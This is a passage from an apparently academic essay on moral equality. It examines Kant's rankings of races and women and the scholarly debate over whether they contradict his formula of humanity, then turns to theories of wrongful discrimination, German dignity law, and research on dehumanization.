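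There is also a less personal case for the debate. American doctors used to let some infants with Down syndrome die, and hospitals still have to decide whom to treat when they can't treat everyone. These decisions depend on beliefs about whose life matters, whether or not philosophers discuss those beliefs, and unstated beliefs are hard to challenge. But even a polite debate is biased, because Joseph can't tell anyone what his life is like. The people who know him best should therefore have a large part in it.

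## Kant's views on race and women

Very few people have impairments like Joseph's, but Kant ranked most of humanity, including people who could reason as well as he could, below white men. He did so in the same years that he wrote that every rational being is an end in itself. Scholars disagree about whether he contradicted himself. If he was consistent, someone could sincerely accept the formula of humanity and still give whole groups of people a lower place in society.

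### The ranking of races

Kant lectured on anthropology and physical geography for decades. Much of what he said about race survives only in his notes and his students' transcripts, but he published some of it. In *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* (1764), he repeated David Hume's claim that no black person had ever accomplished anything great in art or science, and concluded that black and white people seemed to differ as much in their minds as in their colour (2:253). He also wrote that a black carpenter's colour was clear proof that what the man had said was stupid. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race*, Kleingeld (2007) finds that Kant still endorsed Hume's claim in his geography lectures of 1792, although the black poet Phillis Wheatley had published her poems nineteen years earlier.

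*Kant's Racism as a Philosophical Problem* (Ramsauer 2023) collects some of Kant's worst passages on race. The fullest ranking is in his notes for his anthropology lectures in the 1780s (15:877–878). He writes that white people have every talent and can both obey and rule, that the people of India can learn the arts but not the sciences, that Black people can acquire only the culture of servants (most translators write "slaves"), and that Native Americans can't acquire any culture. He adds that the last two groups "cannot govern themselves" and are good only as slaves. He also believed that racial traits pass unchanged from parents to children wherever a family moves, so he didn't expect any group's supposed abilities to improve.

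In 1785, the year of the *Groundwork*, Kant published an essay that defines races by skin colour alone and does not rank them. But he ranked them again in 1788, the year of his second major work on ethics, the *Critique of Practical Reason*. In *On the Use of Teleological Principles in Philosophy*, he cites with approval an argument against freeing slaves, on the grounds that free black people don't take up steady work (8:174n). He also says that Native Americans are too weak for hard labour and rank even lower than black people (8:176).

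We can't excuse Kant by saying that he had heard only one side, because he knew that other people disagreed. His former student Johann Gottfried Herder had described the strength and culture of Native Americans. Reviewing Herder's work in 1785, Kant remarked that a philosopher could find travel reports to prove either that the races had unequal gifts or that they had equal ones (8:62). In the 1788 essay, Kant was replying to Georg Forster, who had sailed around the world with Captain Cook and had attacked both Kant's theory and the enslavement of non-white people. According to Kleingeld, Kant didn't address many of the factual difficulties that Forster raised.

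### Wives and passive citizens

Kant's main statements about the position of women are in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He describes marriage as a relation between equals, then asks whether the law can make the husband his wife's master without violating that equality. He answers that it can, as long as the husband's authority rests only on his natural superiority in promoting the common interest of the household (6:279).

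Kant distinguishes active citizens, who vote, from passive citizens, who are protected by the law but have no say in making it. He thinks that voters must be independent, which people aren't if they rely on somebody else's arrangements for their food and protection. His examples of passive citizens include apprentices, domestic servants, minors and "all women" (6:314). He says that their dependence is "in no way opposed to their freedom and equality as human beings" (6:315). Kant never discussed how his ranking of races fitted his moral theory, but he did consider whether women's dependence conflicted with their equality, and he thought it didn't.

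### Whether Kant had a class of sub-persons

The political philosopher Charles Mills thought that Kant never meant the formula of humanity to cover everyone. He argued that anyone of even the most modest intelligence would see a contradiction between requiring people to treat every human being as an end and allowing black people and Native Americans to be enslaved. He therefore thought it uncharitable to suppose that Kant missed it. Mills concluded that Kant silently worked with a third class between persons and things, which Mills called "sub-persons". He conceded that Kant never mentions such a class, but thought that this reconstruction makes the best sense of everything Kant wrote.

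Kleingeld replies that Kant ascribes personality to human beings as such. At *Groundwork* 4:428, Kant counts all rational beings, including human beings, as ends in themselves. He was also certain that all races belong to one human species, because people of different races can have fertile children together. Mills, in *Kant and Race, Redux*, answers that biological humans needn't be full moral humans. Kant seems to leave some room for this, since he calls the condition of people with the most severe mental impairments an "absence of soul" (7:211–212) but never doubts that they belong to the species.

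*Race, Culture, and the Horizons of Agency* (McNulty 2025) gives a new argument for Mills's interpretation, starting from Kant's technical sense of "culture".

1. Culture is the developed ability to achieve whatever ends one sets (5:431).
2. Kant denies all culture to Native Americans. He allows black people only the culture of servants, which is skill in achieving ends that a master sets.
3. He regards these limits as hereditary and permanent.
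4. So he must think that neither group can set its own ends.
5. But the capacity to set ends is what characterises humanity (6:392).
6. So in Kant's eyes neither group has the humanity that the formula protects.

The fourth step is the weak one. Lucy Allais, a Kant scholar who rejects Mills's interpretation, points out that being able to act for reasons is different from being good at running one's own life. McNulty replies that Allais takes "culture" in its everyday sense, as a way of life. But Allais's distinction also works with the technical sense. Someone can set herself the end of building a boat without having the skill to build one. Kant defines culture as something produced in a *rational being*, so the being must have reason before it has culture. He also thinks that people have a duty to make themselves worthy of their humanity by acquiring culture. They could hardly have that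 duty if they weren't human in the moral sense until they had acquired culture.

Kant's insults also describe people who set ends. The freed slaves in the 1788 footnote become hawkers and innkeepers, or go fishing and hunting. Kant thinks these are poor occupations, but keeping an inn requires deciding to do so and working out how. He says Native Americans care for nothing, but his notes mention their love of freedom and their passion for revenge.

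McNulty's argument still shows how extreme Kant's claims were. If people can't govern themselves and never will, then a master who directs their lives seems to take nothing from them that they could have used. But McNulty's argument covers only Kant's views up to 1794, and Kant's later writings reject this conclusion. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he accuses Europeans of seizing America and parts of Africa as if they belonged to nobody, because the inhabitants "counted as nothing to them". In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says a theory of rights has no place for beings with duties but no rights, such as slaves, since they would be human beings without personality (6:241). The only exception he makes is for criminals whom a court has condemned to become another person's tool. Kant's complaint about the colonies would make no sense if he had silently left non-white people out of the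 class of persons, because the complaint is about how Europeans treat them.

### Whether he changed his mind

Kleingeld thinks Kant was inconsistent in the 1780s and removed the inconsistency in the 1790s. In 1784 he remarked that Europe would probably one day give laws to all the other continents. In 1795 he introduced a new branch of law, cosmopolitan right, which governs how states and foreign individuals treat one another. It forbids Europeans to settle on other peoples' land without a contract. In 1797 he added that settlers mustn't exploit the inhabitants' ignorance when making these contracts, and he rejected the excuse that colonists bring civilisation. He also defended the land rights of peoples who live by hunting and herding, though he had earlier criticised them for not farming. His drafts for *Toward Perpetual Peace* condemn the slave trade itself as a violation of the rights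 of black people. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*, Kleingeld describes the same change in Kant's view of empire, which he endorsed until the early 1790s.

This is good evidence that Kant changed his mind about what Europeans may do to other people, but weaker evidence that he stopped ranking them. He didn't think that people's rights depended on their talents, so he could have condemned the mistreatment of people he still considered inferior. Kleingeld does have some evidence that he dropped the ranking. Kant credits Native Americans and medieval knights with the same military courage (8:365), and the short section on race in his *Anthropology* (1798) contains no ranking. But he never said that he had been wrong, and Robert Bernasconi and Huaping Lu-Adler, who have both written at length on Kant and race, deny that he gave up the hierarchy. A ranking also appeared in the *Physical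 Geography* published under his name in 1802, though its editor used old material, some of it decades old.

Kleingeld also denies that we can remove Kant's racism by deleting the offensive sentences. Kant's basic principles don't mention race, but his racism could still have affected which problems he thought worth discussing and which principles he drew from the basic ones. In the 1780s he hoped for a legal order among states but did not discuss the rights of people in the colonies, and he had to add a new part to his theory to correct this. A modern Kantian who adopted the theory of the 1780s without the racist remarks would still be leaving out those rights.

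Kleingeld adds in a footnote that Kant's views on women didn't improve in the same way. The list that includes "all women" comes from the same 1797 book in which he rejects slavery.

### How someone could miss the contradiction

Allais agrees with Mills that the contradiction is dramatic, but thinks it's a mistake to look for an interpretation that removes it. On her view, Kant is an example of how racism works. People find reasons for antipathies they didn't reach by reasoning, and even intelligent people can keep those antipathies against the evidence and their own principles.

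Mills's argument assumes that a great philosopher would have done better, but skill at argument also helps people defend what they want to believe. Kant's review of Herder fits this explanation well. He wrote there that the evidence on race could support either side, which gave him every reason to suspend judgment, but three years later he relied on a secondhand report by a defender of slavery. The explanation is also plausible for intelligent people in general. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while he owned slaves, and he said himself that slavery was unjust.

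Lu-Adler thinks Kant's moral theory and his racial theory can't contradict each other because they have different subjects. The moral theory is about human beings considered only as rational, and the racial theory is about human beings with bodies, living in particular climates. But Kant didn't keep these subjects apart for long. The *Metaphysics of Morals* applies his moral principles to marriages, servants and colonies, and therefore to people with bodies. Lu-Adler argues more persuasively that scholars have concentrated too much on what Kant believed and neglected his influence. Whether or not his views were consistent, he taught his ranking of races to students for decades, and they had no reason to think that a professor famous for his moral theory was violating it.

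### Whether there was a contradiction at all

Ramsauer also doubts that the contradiction is as obvious as Mills, Allais and Kleingeld assume, and asks which two statements are supposed to conflict. Slavery is one candidate, since treating a person as a living tool certainly conflicts with treating him as an end. But according to Ramsauer, when Kant writes that some races are good only as slaves, he is making a false claim about their abilities, and he doesn't infer that anybody may enslave them. Kant thought that a person's being good at a task had no bearing on whether others may force him to do it. In a note from the 1770s, he wrote that people could rule over others as slaves, but that such evils had to end one day (15:230).

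This is too generous to the 1788 footnote. The author Kant cites there was arguing against emancipation during the dispute over it, and Kant called the man who reported the argument knowledgeable. Kleingeld reads the footnote as an endorsement of a pro-slavery text. Lu-Adler's description of Kant as morally indifferent to slavery probably fits the 1770s and 1780s best. In an essay on race from the 1770s, Kant mentions that planters in Surinam use Native American slaves in the house and black slaves in the fields because, he says, Native Americans are too weak for field work (2:438n). He uses this to illustrate how climate affects the body, and says nothing about whether anyone should be a slave. Someone could write this without thinking that slaves are things, if their suffering mattered so little to him that he didn't think to mention it.

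The other possible contradiction concerns political inequality. If Kant thought that non-white people couldn't govern themselves, he presumably wouldn't have given them equal political rights, although he never says what rights they should have within a state. Ramsauer argues that even this wouldn't contradict Kant's principle as Kant understood it, because he held that women are ends in themselves but may not vote. Ramsauer points out that it would be circular to answer that Kant contradicted himself about women too, because we would be rejecting his account of what moral equality requires on the basis of our own assumptions about what it requires.

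Ramsauer concludes that Kant's equality is real but too thin to be much use against racism. It rules out owning people but doesn't clearly rule out ranking them by talent or excluding them from government.

Kant's theory of rights contains more than Ramsauer's description suggests. At 6:237–238 he says that every human being has an innate equality, which consists in not being bound by others to more than one can bind them to in return. A wife who must obey her husband, when he needn't obey her, is bound to more than she can bind him to. Kant would answer that she shares the aims of the household and that her husband is better at pursuing them. But he says that the husband's authority must rest *only* on this superiority. If she is the better manager, then by his argument she should have the right to command, or at least her husband shouldn't. Kant gives this right to all husbands, so his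 rule doesn't follow from his reason for it.

Kant's exclusion of women from voting also conflicts with his own test of independence. Suppose a baker dies and his widow runs the bakery, pays the rent and employs two journeymen. She doesn't depend on anyone else's arrangements for her food, so she passes the test and should vote. Kant excludes her anyway, because his list of people without a vote includes "all women". This objection doesn't rely on a modern idea of equality.

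Ramsauer could accept both points, having claimed only that the conflict isn't obvious and that a more developed Kantian theory might exclude Kant's prejudices. But the two points do mean that Kant's views on women fail by his own stated standards. Ramsauer's criticism remains strong in the case of the widow's servant. Kant's test would still deny the servant a vote, and his principle that all persons are ends doesn't settle whether a servant should have one.

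### Whether passive citizens could rise

Kant thinks that passive citizens can become active. He ends the passage at 6:315 by requiring that the laws active citizens make be compatible with everyone's freedom and equality, which means that anyone can work his way up from the passive condition to the active one. For example, an apprentice can become a master baker, and a child grows up. If "anyone" includes women, Kant excluded them from voting only until they became independent, and the law has to let them do so.

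Helga Varden, a Kant scholar who has defended his theory of right as a resource for feminists, argues that Kant expected the traditional differences between men and women to last but didn't make them a moral ideal, and that he gave all citizens, including women, a right to work their way up to active citizenship. This reading gets some support from a 1784 essay in which Kant says that almost everyone, including "the entire fair sex", is afraid to think independently (8:35). He blames this partly on people's own laziness and partly on the guardians who have taught them to be afraid, neither of which is a fact about women's nature.

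In an essay from 1793, however, Kant says that a voter must be his own master, *apart from* the natural requirement of not being a child or a woman (8:295). A man could become his own master by acquiring some property or a trade, and a boy would grow up, but a woman could never meet the natural requirement. McNulty borrows a distinction from Mari Mikkola, who has defended a more favourable account of Kant's views on women's agency. People may have a trait "by nature" in the sense that they can't change it, or in the sense that it's desirable for them to have it. If Kant meant the second, a woman could become independent even though he would rather she didn't, but his words in 1793 suggest the first. Varden's interpretation gives the better Kantian theory, but Kant himself probably didn't expect women to vote.

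A right to rise would also do little for people Kant believed incapable of rising. Suppose a state followed 6:315 and let any man of any race become independent and vote, but its officials all believed what Kant wrote in his notes. They would see no point in building schools for black children or lending a black carpenter money for a workshop. Hardly any of these children would grow up to be independent, and the officials would take this as proof that they were right. The philosopher Emmanuel Eze criticised Kant for a similar mistake, pointing out that Kant observed that some peoples had educated others and controlled them with weapons, but never asked whether the conquest had caused the "immaturity" of the conquered.

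### An end with a lower place everywhere

In Kant's Königsberg, nobody may kill a merchant's wife, sell her or break a contract with her, and Kant would say that she has dignity. But she has to obey her husband, she can't vote or attend the university, and a man has to speak for her in legal matters. Kant says that women of any age are immature in civil affairs and that the husband is his wife's natural guardian (7:209). Does he regard the merchant's wife as less of an end?

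The interests of a merchant's wife needn't count for less, since her husband might put her comfort before his own and the men who make the laws might think about women's welfare every day. But her authority counts for much less, because in every institution somebody else decides what is good for her. Kant objected to this when a lord looked after his serfs according to the lord's own ideas of happiness. Her position also differs from that of someone with a lower place in only one institution. An apprentice obeys his master at work, but he can leave, he may be a master himself in ten years, and he may outrank his master in the church choir. The merchant's wife has a lower place wherever she goes, for her whole life, because she is a woman.

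Someone can be acknowledged as an end and still be regarded as less of one. Kant's acknowledgment of a wife as an end protects her from being owned, but it did not lead him to question any of the arrangements that put her below her husband.

Thomas Hill and Bernard Boxill think Kant's moral theory mainly needs better facts. They argue that if Kant had known that women and non-white people were as able as white men, he would have had no grounds for ranking them lower. Ramsauer objects that letting an inquiry into a group's abilities decide whether its members are fit for equality gives racists the investigation they want, and that someone will always ask for another study. Ramsauer also objects that we would still have to explain why talent should decide who takes part in politics. The first objection applies to the opponents of slavery who cited Wheatley's poems, though they could hardly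 have left Hume's claim unanswered.

Other Kantians argue that equal standing itself requires certain social and political conditions. Varden's interpretation points in this direction, because if everyone has a right to become an active citizen, a state that makes this impossible for some people violates their right, even if it affirms their dignity. Elvira Basevich, who draws on Kant for a theory of racial justice, goes further in *The Category of Moral Persons* (2022), which argues against Mills's later attempt to base an anti-racist politics on moral personhood. On Basevich's view, the moral equality of persons is necessary but not sufficient for repairing past injustice. We also need to know which economic reforms a state may enforce for the sake of equal opportunity, and we need an account of meaningful work that condemns confining people to certain jobs because of who they are.

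Ramsauer finds Basevich's proposals for racial justice compelling but asks where they come from. If Kant's formula was compatible with his own picture of society, the formula alone can't condemn that picture. Ramsauer quotes the political theorist Charles Beitz, who described this difficulty in a book on political equality. A principle of equality abstract enough for everyone to accept doesn't tell us which institutions it requires, while one precise enough to settle that, such as the principle that every adult's vote must count the same, assumes what our opponents deny.

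This leaves room for Kantian accounts of equality, since hardly any moral principle settles practical questions without further premises. But Varden and Basevich have to defend those premises openly. They can't tell someone who accepts the formula and opposes votes for women that he has just misread it. Varden is in the better position, because Kant says that nobody should be bound to others more than they are bound in return, and that anyone may rise. Basevich's claim about work has less support in Kant, who thought that woodcutters and servants could be fully ends in themselves while remaining in those positions.

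## Discrimination and equal consideration

Kantians who think that moral equality requires more than Kant saw have to explain what it takes to treat people as equals. Sometimes it means giving one person more than another. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer imagines a rescuer with two doses of morphine who reaches two earthquake victims, one in agony from a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. One dose wouldn't do much for the victim with the crushed leg, and a second would still relieve more pain in her than it would in the other victim. So if the rescuer cares equally about equal amounts of pain, whoever feels them, she gives both doses to the victim with the crushed leg.

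The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar distinction about governments. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separated the right to equal treatment, meaning the same share of something, from the right to treatment as an equal, meaning the same concern and respect as anyone else. A hospital can respect its patients' right to treatment as equals while spending a hundred times more on one than on another. Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, reads Dworkin as requiring a state to treat each person as well as it treats others, and to treat those others well. A government that let everybody's drinking water go bad would treat people alike but would not treat anyone as an equal in Dworkin's sense.

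Equal consideration therefore allows many distinctions between people. Hellman (2014) points out in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* that states let people drive at sixteen but not before, and give food stamps only to the poor. A theory of wrongful discrimination has to explain when such distinctions fail to treat people as moral equals. One obvious answer is that they fail when somebody regards the people they disadvantage as less of an end.

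Three decisions by an imaginary bus company help test this answer. First, the company makes Roma passengers sit at the back, and its director says openly that respectable people shouldn't have to sit beside them. Second, it cancels the only route to Eastfield, the district where most of the town's Roma live. The planners have nothing against the Roma, but they relied on a survey of commuters that left Eastfield out, and nobody thought to ask how its residents would get to the clinic. Third, the company promotes drivers to management only after ten unbroken years of service, because the directors sincerely believe that long service makes better managers. A driver who stops work to look after a baby has to start the ten years again, and no woman has ever become a manager.

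Lawyers would call the seating rule direct discrimination because it singles out a group. The cancelled route and the promotion rule look more like indirect discrimination, in which a practice puts one group at a disproportionate disadvantage without singling anyone out.

### What a seat on the bus expresses

Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An action demeans someone if it expresses that she is less worthy of concern or respect and the agent has the power to put her down. It doesn't matter what the agent thinks. If the director privately admired the Roma and made them sit at the back only to please other customers, the seating rule would still express the same thing.

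What a rule expresses depends on the society around it. Hellman compares the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama, with a school bus that seats teenagers at the back and small children near the driver. The school's rule doesn't express contempt for teenagers, because nobody has shut them out of the rest of social life and they like sitting at the back.

Hellman also denies that people must feel humiliated to be demeaned. Rosa Parks defiantly refused to give up her seat on a Montgomery bus in 1955. Nelson Mandela kept his dignity on Robben Island, where his jailers made black prisoners wear short trousers, as boys did, while other prisoners wore long ones. Hellman argues that the city and the prison still demeaned them, just as a boss has given an order even if the employee ignores it. This is an advantage of her account, since people who have accepted a lower place, like Hill's deferential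 wife, may not feel demeaned either.

On Hellman's account, an employee who spits at her boss usually only insults him, because she has no power over him. Moreau objects that a white employee who spits at her Black boss in front of other white employees can lower his standing, because of the history between Black and white people. Hellman could accept this, since she allows for unusual circumstances, but Moreau thinks the relative power of social groups matters in almost every case.

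The cancelled route is harder for Hellman, because it doesn't seem to express anything. She raises the problem herself, using the example of an employer who turns down a disabled applicant because adapting the workplace would cost too much. She answers that we can also show disrespect by failing to consider someone's interests adequately, as a child does when she leaves dirty dishes all over the kitchen where her parent has to cook. Everyday thoughtlessness isn't serious enough to demean anyone, but thoughtlessness may be demeaning when someone's chance to work or marry is at stake.

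On this extended account, the company may have demeaned the people of Eastfield, who need to reach a clinic. But the idea of expression now explains very little. The planners' mistake was not considering people, which would have been wrong even if nobody could have read a message into it. As for the promotion rule, Moreau reports that Hellman now thinks indirect discrimination is usually wrong for some other reason, such as compounding an earlier injustice.

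### Giving people less than their due

Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone's personhood, which includes both her equality with others and her autonomy. Respecting her as an equal means giving her interests the same weight as other people's unless there is a good reason to discount them. A paramedic who gives Anna's interests half weight because of the kind of person she is violates this requirement, so of all these theories Eidelson's comes closest to identifying wrongful discrimination with regarding someone as less of an end.

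Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, rejects Eidelson's account but first tries to state it precisely. Suppose one employer counts Dalit applicants' interests at half their proper weight and Brahmins' at full weight, while another counts Dalits' at full weight and Brahmins' at double. Dalits do equally badly with both, so it isn't enough to ask whether their interests get less than full weight. Comparing the two groups' weights isn't enough either, because firefighters who save babies before parrots are presumably right to give the parrots' interests less weight. Thomsen therefore compares the fraction of its proper weight that each interest gets. Both employers give Dalits' interests half the fraction they give Brahmins', while the firefighters give babies' and parrots' interests their full proper weight.

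The seating rule clearly involves disrespect in this sense. Eidelson calls it contempt if the director knows that the Roma matter as much as anyone and discounts their interests anyway. Kant uses the word more broadly. The planners showed disrespect too, because merely failing to recognise someone can be enough. They gave the residents' interests no weight because they never thought about them. This explains the cancelled route better than Hellman's account does, since it doesn't require the company to have expressed anything.

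The directors who made the promotion rule may not have disrespected anyone. Perhaps they gave women's interests full weight and still decided that long service mattered enough to justify the rule. Eidelson accepts that many kinds of discrimination are wrong only because of their effects, and this might be one of them. But rules like this often stay in place because nobody has reconsidered them for years. If women complain and the directors won't find out whether a driver with ten years of interrupted service would do just as well, the directors have begun to discount the women's interests, whatever they thought when they made the rule.

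The other side of Eidelson's account concerns autonomy. People often complain that discrimination fails to treat them as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, takes this complaint to be a demand for recognition respect. He doesn't think it requires us to give up generalisations, which nobody could do. Suppose the company won't hire young men from Eastfield as drivers because they have more accidents on average. The statistic may be accurate, but an applicant with a clean record could reasonably complain that the company had decided what kind of driver he was without looking at anything he had done.

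### Whether harm is enough

Thomsen thinks we can explain why discrimination is bad without mentioning disrespect. On a harm-based account, discrimination is bad to the extent that it harms the person it disfavours, or others. All three of the company's decisions cause harm. The Roma suffer stigma on the buses and can't get to the clinic, and women lose pay and promotion. A woman who spends twenty years in the same job loses just as much whatever the directors were thinking, and on this account she doesn't have to prove what they thought.

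Thomsen allows that disrespect reflects badly on a person's character and can make her blameworthy, but he denies that it counts against what she does. He draws on an argument by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who imagines two people doing painful experiments on animals for a small human benefit, in a world where animals have the same moral status as humans. One experimenter reasonably but mistakenly believes that they don't, and the other knows that they do. Only the first misjudges the animals' status, yet the second seems to act worse, if there is any difference.

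Eidelson answers that both experimenters give the animals' interests too little weight, and that the second adds contempt. Thomsen replies with a case in which two researchers are testing a cure for a serious disease, and the benefits are great enough that they could permissibly test it on human volunteers. Both choose rats, which we are to suppose have lower status than humans. One discounts the rats' interests, while the other gives them their proper weight and reaches the same decision. Thomsen thinks the first researcher's experiment is no worse than the second's, although we may think less of the first researcher.

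This is convincing about the rats, just as Parfit was right that his gangster does nothing wrong by paying for his coffee. But both researchers do what a respectful person could have done. Cases are harder when someone discounts another person's interests, acts differently as a result, and happens to do no harm. Suppose the bus company throws away every Roma driver's application unread, and by luck all the applicants have just accepted better jobs. They lose nothing, but most people would think the company had wronged them.

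Parr and Slavny use cases of harmless discrimination to defend the disrespect-based account, and Thomsen answers that we can explain our reactions to these cases in other ways. We might, for example, be reacting to the recruiter's bad character. But this doesn't explain why the company should apologise to the applicants in particular. They have a complaint that a stranger who hears the story doesn't have, and the natural explanation is that the company treated *them* as if they counted for less.

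### More than one wrong

Since each account handles some of the bus company's decisions better than others, there may be more than one thing wrong with discrimination. Moreau defends a pluralist view like this. She thinks we should look mainly at what happens to the people who lose out, and identifies at least three ways discrimination can fail to treat them as equals. It can subordinate them to others, deny them a freedom they have a right to, or leave them without a basic good, meaning something they need to take part in their society as equals.

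Moreau finds four features in most cases of unjust subordination. Members of the group have less power and authority in many parts of life. Other people show them less deference, or condemn them, because of a trait. Stereotypes about the trait make this seem reasonable. Finally, there are structural accommodations, her term for policies or physical structures that quietly suit the dominant group. For example, university department meetings held from four to six suit people who have someone else to collect their children, and a mother who leaves early looks as if she isn't serious about her work.

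The promotion rule fits this description. It favours drivers who have somebody at home to look after the baby, but it looks neutral, so women who want it changed seem to be asking for a favour. When none of the women become managers, people conclude that women aren't suited to management.

A rule can suit some people better than others without being unjust. Shops that close at night are inconvenient for people who work then. Moreau thinks this would not affect night workers' standing if they were all surgeons and judges. But if they are mostly cleaners and security guards, many of them immigrants whom others already mistrust, early closing can help keep them in a low position.

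Moreau's example of a basic good is safe drinking water, which many indigenous reserves in Canada lack. According to Moreau, the federal government is responsible for 80 per cent of the funding for their water systems, but its funding has been too low and unpredictable, and it hasn't checked whether communities can find the other 20 per cent. This could happen without any official deciding that indigenous people should drink dirty water. The people of Eastfield could make a similar complaint about the clinic without having to find out what the planners were thinking.

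Moreau is referring to deliberative freedom. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, a chapter of the same book, she defines it as the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a personal trait, or what others assume about it, as a drawback. A Roma woman lacks this freedom if she can't plan a shopping trip without wondering how the driver will treat her.

Moreau also distinguishes wronging people from acting wrongly all things considered. If long service really did prevent fatal accidents, the company might be justified in keeping its promotion rule, but women would still have a complaint that the company should try to address.

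Kolodny (2020), in *Discrimination, Subordination, and Pluralism*, suspects that Moreau distinguishes more wrongs than she needs to. The water example shows why someone might agree, since everybody has a right to safe water and it isn't obvious what the charge of discrimination adds. Moreau would answer that other communities in the same country get safe water easily, so the people on the reserves are also being treated as inferiors. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, argues that deliberative freedom adds no separate ground for complaint, and that Moreau is closer to Hellman than she admits. He also thinks she never explains when and why social subordination is wrong. This last objection is the most serious, because even a detailed description of how a society puts women below men doesn't tell us what is wrong with doing so unless we already think women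 and men are equals.

Even so, Moreau gives the best account of the promotion rule. The directors may regard women fully as ends and still run a company in which women stay at the bottom. The idea of a lesser end explains what is wrong with the seating rule and the cancelled route, but not everything that is wrong with discrimination.

### People as objects

These theories all concern people who are treated worse than somebody else, but German constitutional law has a principle that requires no comparison. Article 1 of the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, declares human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig proposed what lawyers call the object formula, which holds that the state violates dignity when it degrades a particular human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. "Mere means" comes from Kant's formula of humanity, and "replaceable" recalls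 his remark that things with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Dürig, a Catholic, also drew on Christian thought.

The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula, and its best-known use came in 2006, when the court struck down part of the Aviation Security Act. Germany had passed the act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The provision allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if terrorists were about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The court rejected it because the constitution didn't allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this way, and because the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects of an operation to save other people.

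The government's defenders argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, and that people who board a plane accept the risk. The court replied that human life has the same protection no matter how short it will be, and that it was quite unrealistic to suppose that passengers had consented. It found that shooting down a plane with only the terrorists on board would not violate their dignity, because they would bear the consequences of their own choices.

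The court's term "object" covers more than Kant's "means", at least as Kleingeld understands it. The minister doesn't need the passengers for anything, and an empty plane would suit him better. Mieth and Rosenthal would say he treats them as obstacles. White, by contrast, is useful to the bystander because her body will stop the train. The court also held that everyone has dignity whatever their mental condition, achievements or social status, so it protects people like Joseph whether or not they can reason.

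The Basic Law's separate equality clause would not have helped the passengers, because a minister who shot down every such plane, whoever was on board, would be treating everybody alike. So would a police force that tortured every suspect. The object formula therefore sets a standard of decent treatment that doesn't depend on how others fare, which Dworkin's idea of treating people as equals also requires. It is also much stricter than an ordinary equality clause, since the state can justify some unequal treatment but can't justify violating dignity. Many people find this strictness hard to accept when the plane is heading for a full stadium.

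The formula is less useful against milder kinds of unequal regard. It would be an exaggeration to say that hospital staff who make some patients wait an extra hour reduce them to objects, and even more of one to say this of the promotion rule. But when the court considered banning a far-right party in 2017, it held that dignity is also incompatible with a legally lower status and with humiliating unequal treatment. A public bus company that made the Roma sit at the back would clearly violate dignity in this sense.

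### Moral equals and social equals

Basic equality is a claim about people's status. Relational equality is the social ideal that people should live together without some ranking above others. Waldron (2024), in *Basic and Relational Equality*, argues that the two are different and that relational equality needs basic equality as its foundation. A dog spends its life obeying its owner, and hardly anyone objects that they should relate as equals. When a wife has to live that way, we object because we already think she is her husband's equal. This argument only partly answers Sangiovanni's question about subordination, because it doesn't show that moral equals have to be social equals.

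Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes moral equality from social equality, and people can have the first without the second. Monks may believe that all souls are equal before God and still obey their abbot in everything. Kant thought that a wife could be her husband's equal as a human being and still be subject to his commands. To get from moral equality to social equality, we need a reason why being socially below someone is incompatible with getting the respect due to an equal.

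In *The Social Nature of Kantian Dignity*, Garcia finds such a reason in Kant's *Anthropology*. Kant says there that anyone who can be happy only as another person chooses is right to feel unhappy, however kind the other person is. Garcia concludes that people can't fully realise their dignity apart from their relations with others. Humphries (2021) similarly argues that recognition respect consists mainly in standing in certain social relations rather than in how others see us. On this view, the merchant's wife in Königsberg lacks some of the respect she is due even if her husband adores her, because everything she has depends on his continued affection.

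This is a good argument against a husband's power over his wife, but not against every kind of rank. Moreau points out that a commanding officer can't organise a unit unless soldiers obey him, though this doesn't entitle him to make the women walk ten paces behind the men. Rank is much easier to defend when the job requires it and it applies only at work. A bus driver can take orders from her manager all day and still be his equal, as long as he has no say over her evenings and she has a fair chance of getting his job.

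## Evidence on how people rank other groups

Eidelson's theory of discrimination assumes that people sometimes give others less than their due weight. Psychologists have mostly studied dehumanization, which is slightly different because it means seeing people as less than human. Someone can do either without the other. A nurse can think of her patients as fully human and still care less whether some of them live. A father may think that his baby lacks most human abilities and care about him more than anyone. So a measure of dehumanization is only indirect evidence about whom people give less weight.

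### The "Ascent of Man" scale

From about 2000, most researchers looked for subtle signs of dehumanization. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) instead asked people directly how "evolved" they thought the average member of each group was. Participants answered by moving a slider from 0 to 100 alongside the familiar picture of evolution, in which five silhouettes lead from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human.

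In the first study, 172 Americans rated Europeans and Japanese people about as high as Americans, and Chinese people, South Koreans and Mexican immigrants somewhat lower. They rated Arabs 10.6 points below Americans and Muslims 14.0 points below. The instructions mentioned that some people "seem no different than lower animals", which could have encouraged low ratings, so the researchers showed the scale to another 96 Americans without instructions. The averages hardly changed, at about 91 for Americans and 78 for Muslims. Ratings of Muslims varied much more than ratings of Americans, so the gap probably comes largely from a minority who rated Muslims very low.

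Groups with less power also dehumanize other groups. According to *The Enemy as Animal*, Israelis and Palestinians dehumanized each other to an extreme and comparable degree during the 2014 Gaza war. Beyond Conflict's *A New Approach to Target Dehumanization* reports that people in every cultural context surveyed dehumanized at least one group.

### Animals and machines

The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two ways of denying that people are fully human. Animalistic dehumanization denies them the traits that separate humans from other animals, such as civility, rationality and maturity. Mechanistic dehumanization denies them the traits that separate humans from machines, such as warmth, emotion and depth. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* explains that the two lists differ because people think of politeness as unique to humans but not part of human nature, and of curiosity as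 part of human nature but not unique to humans.

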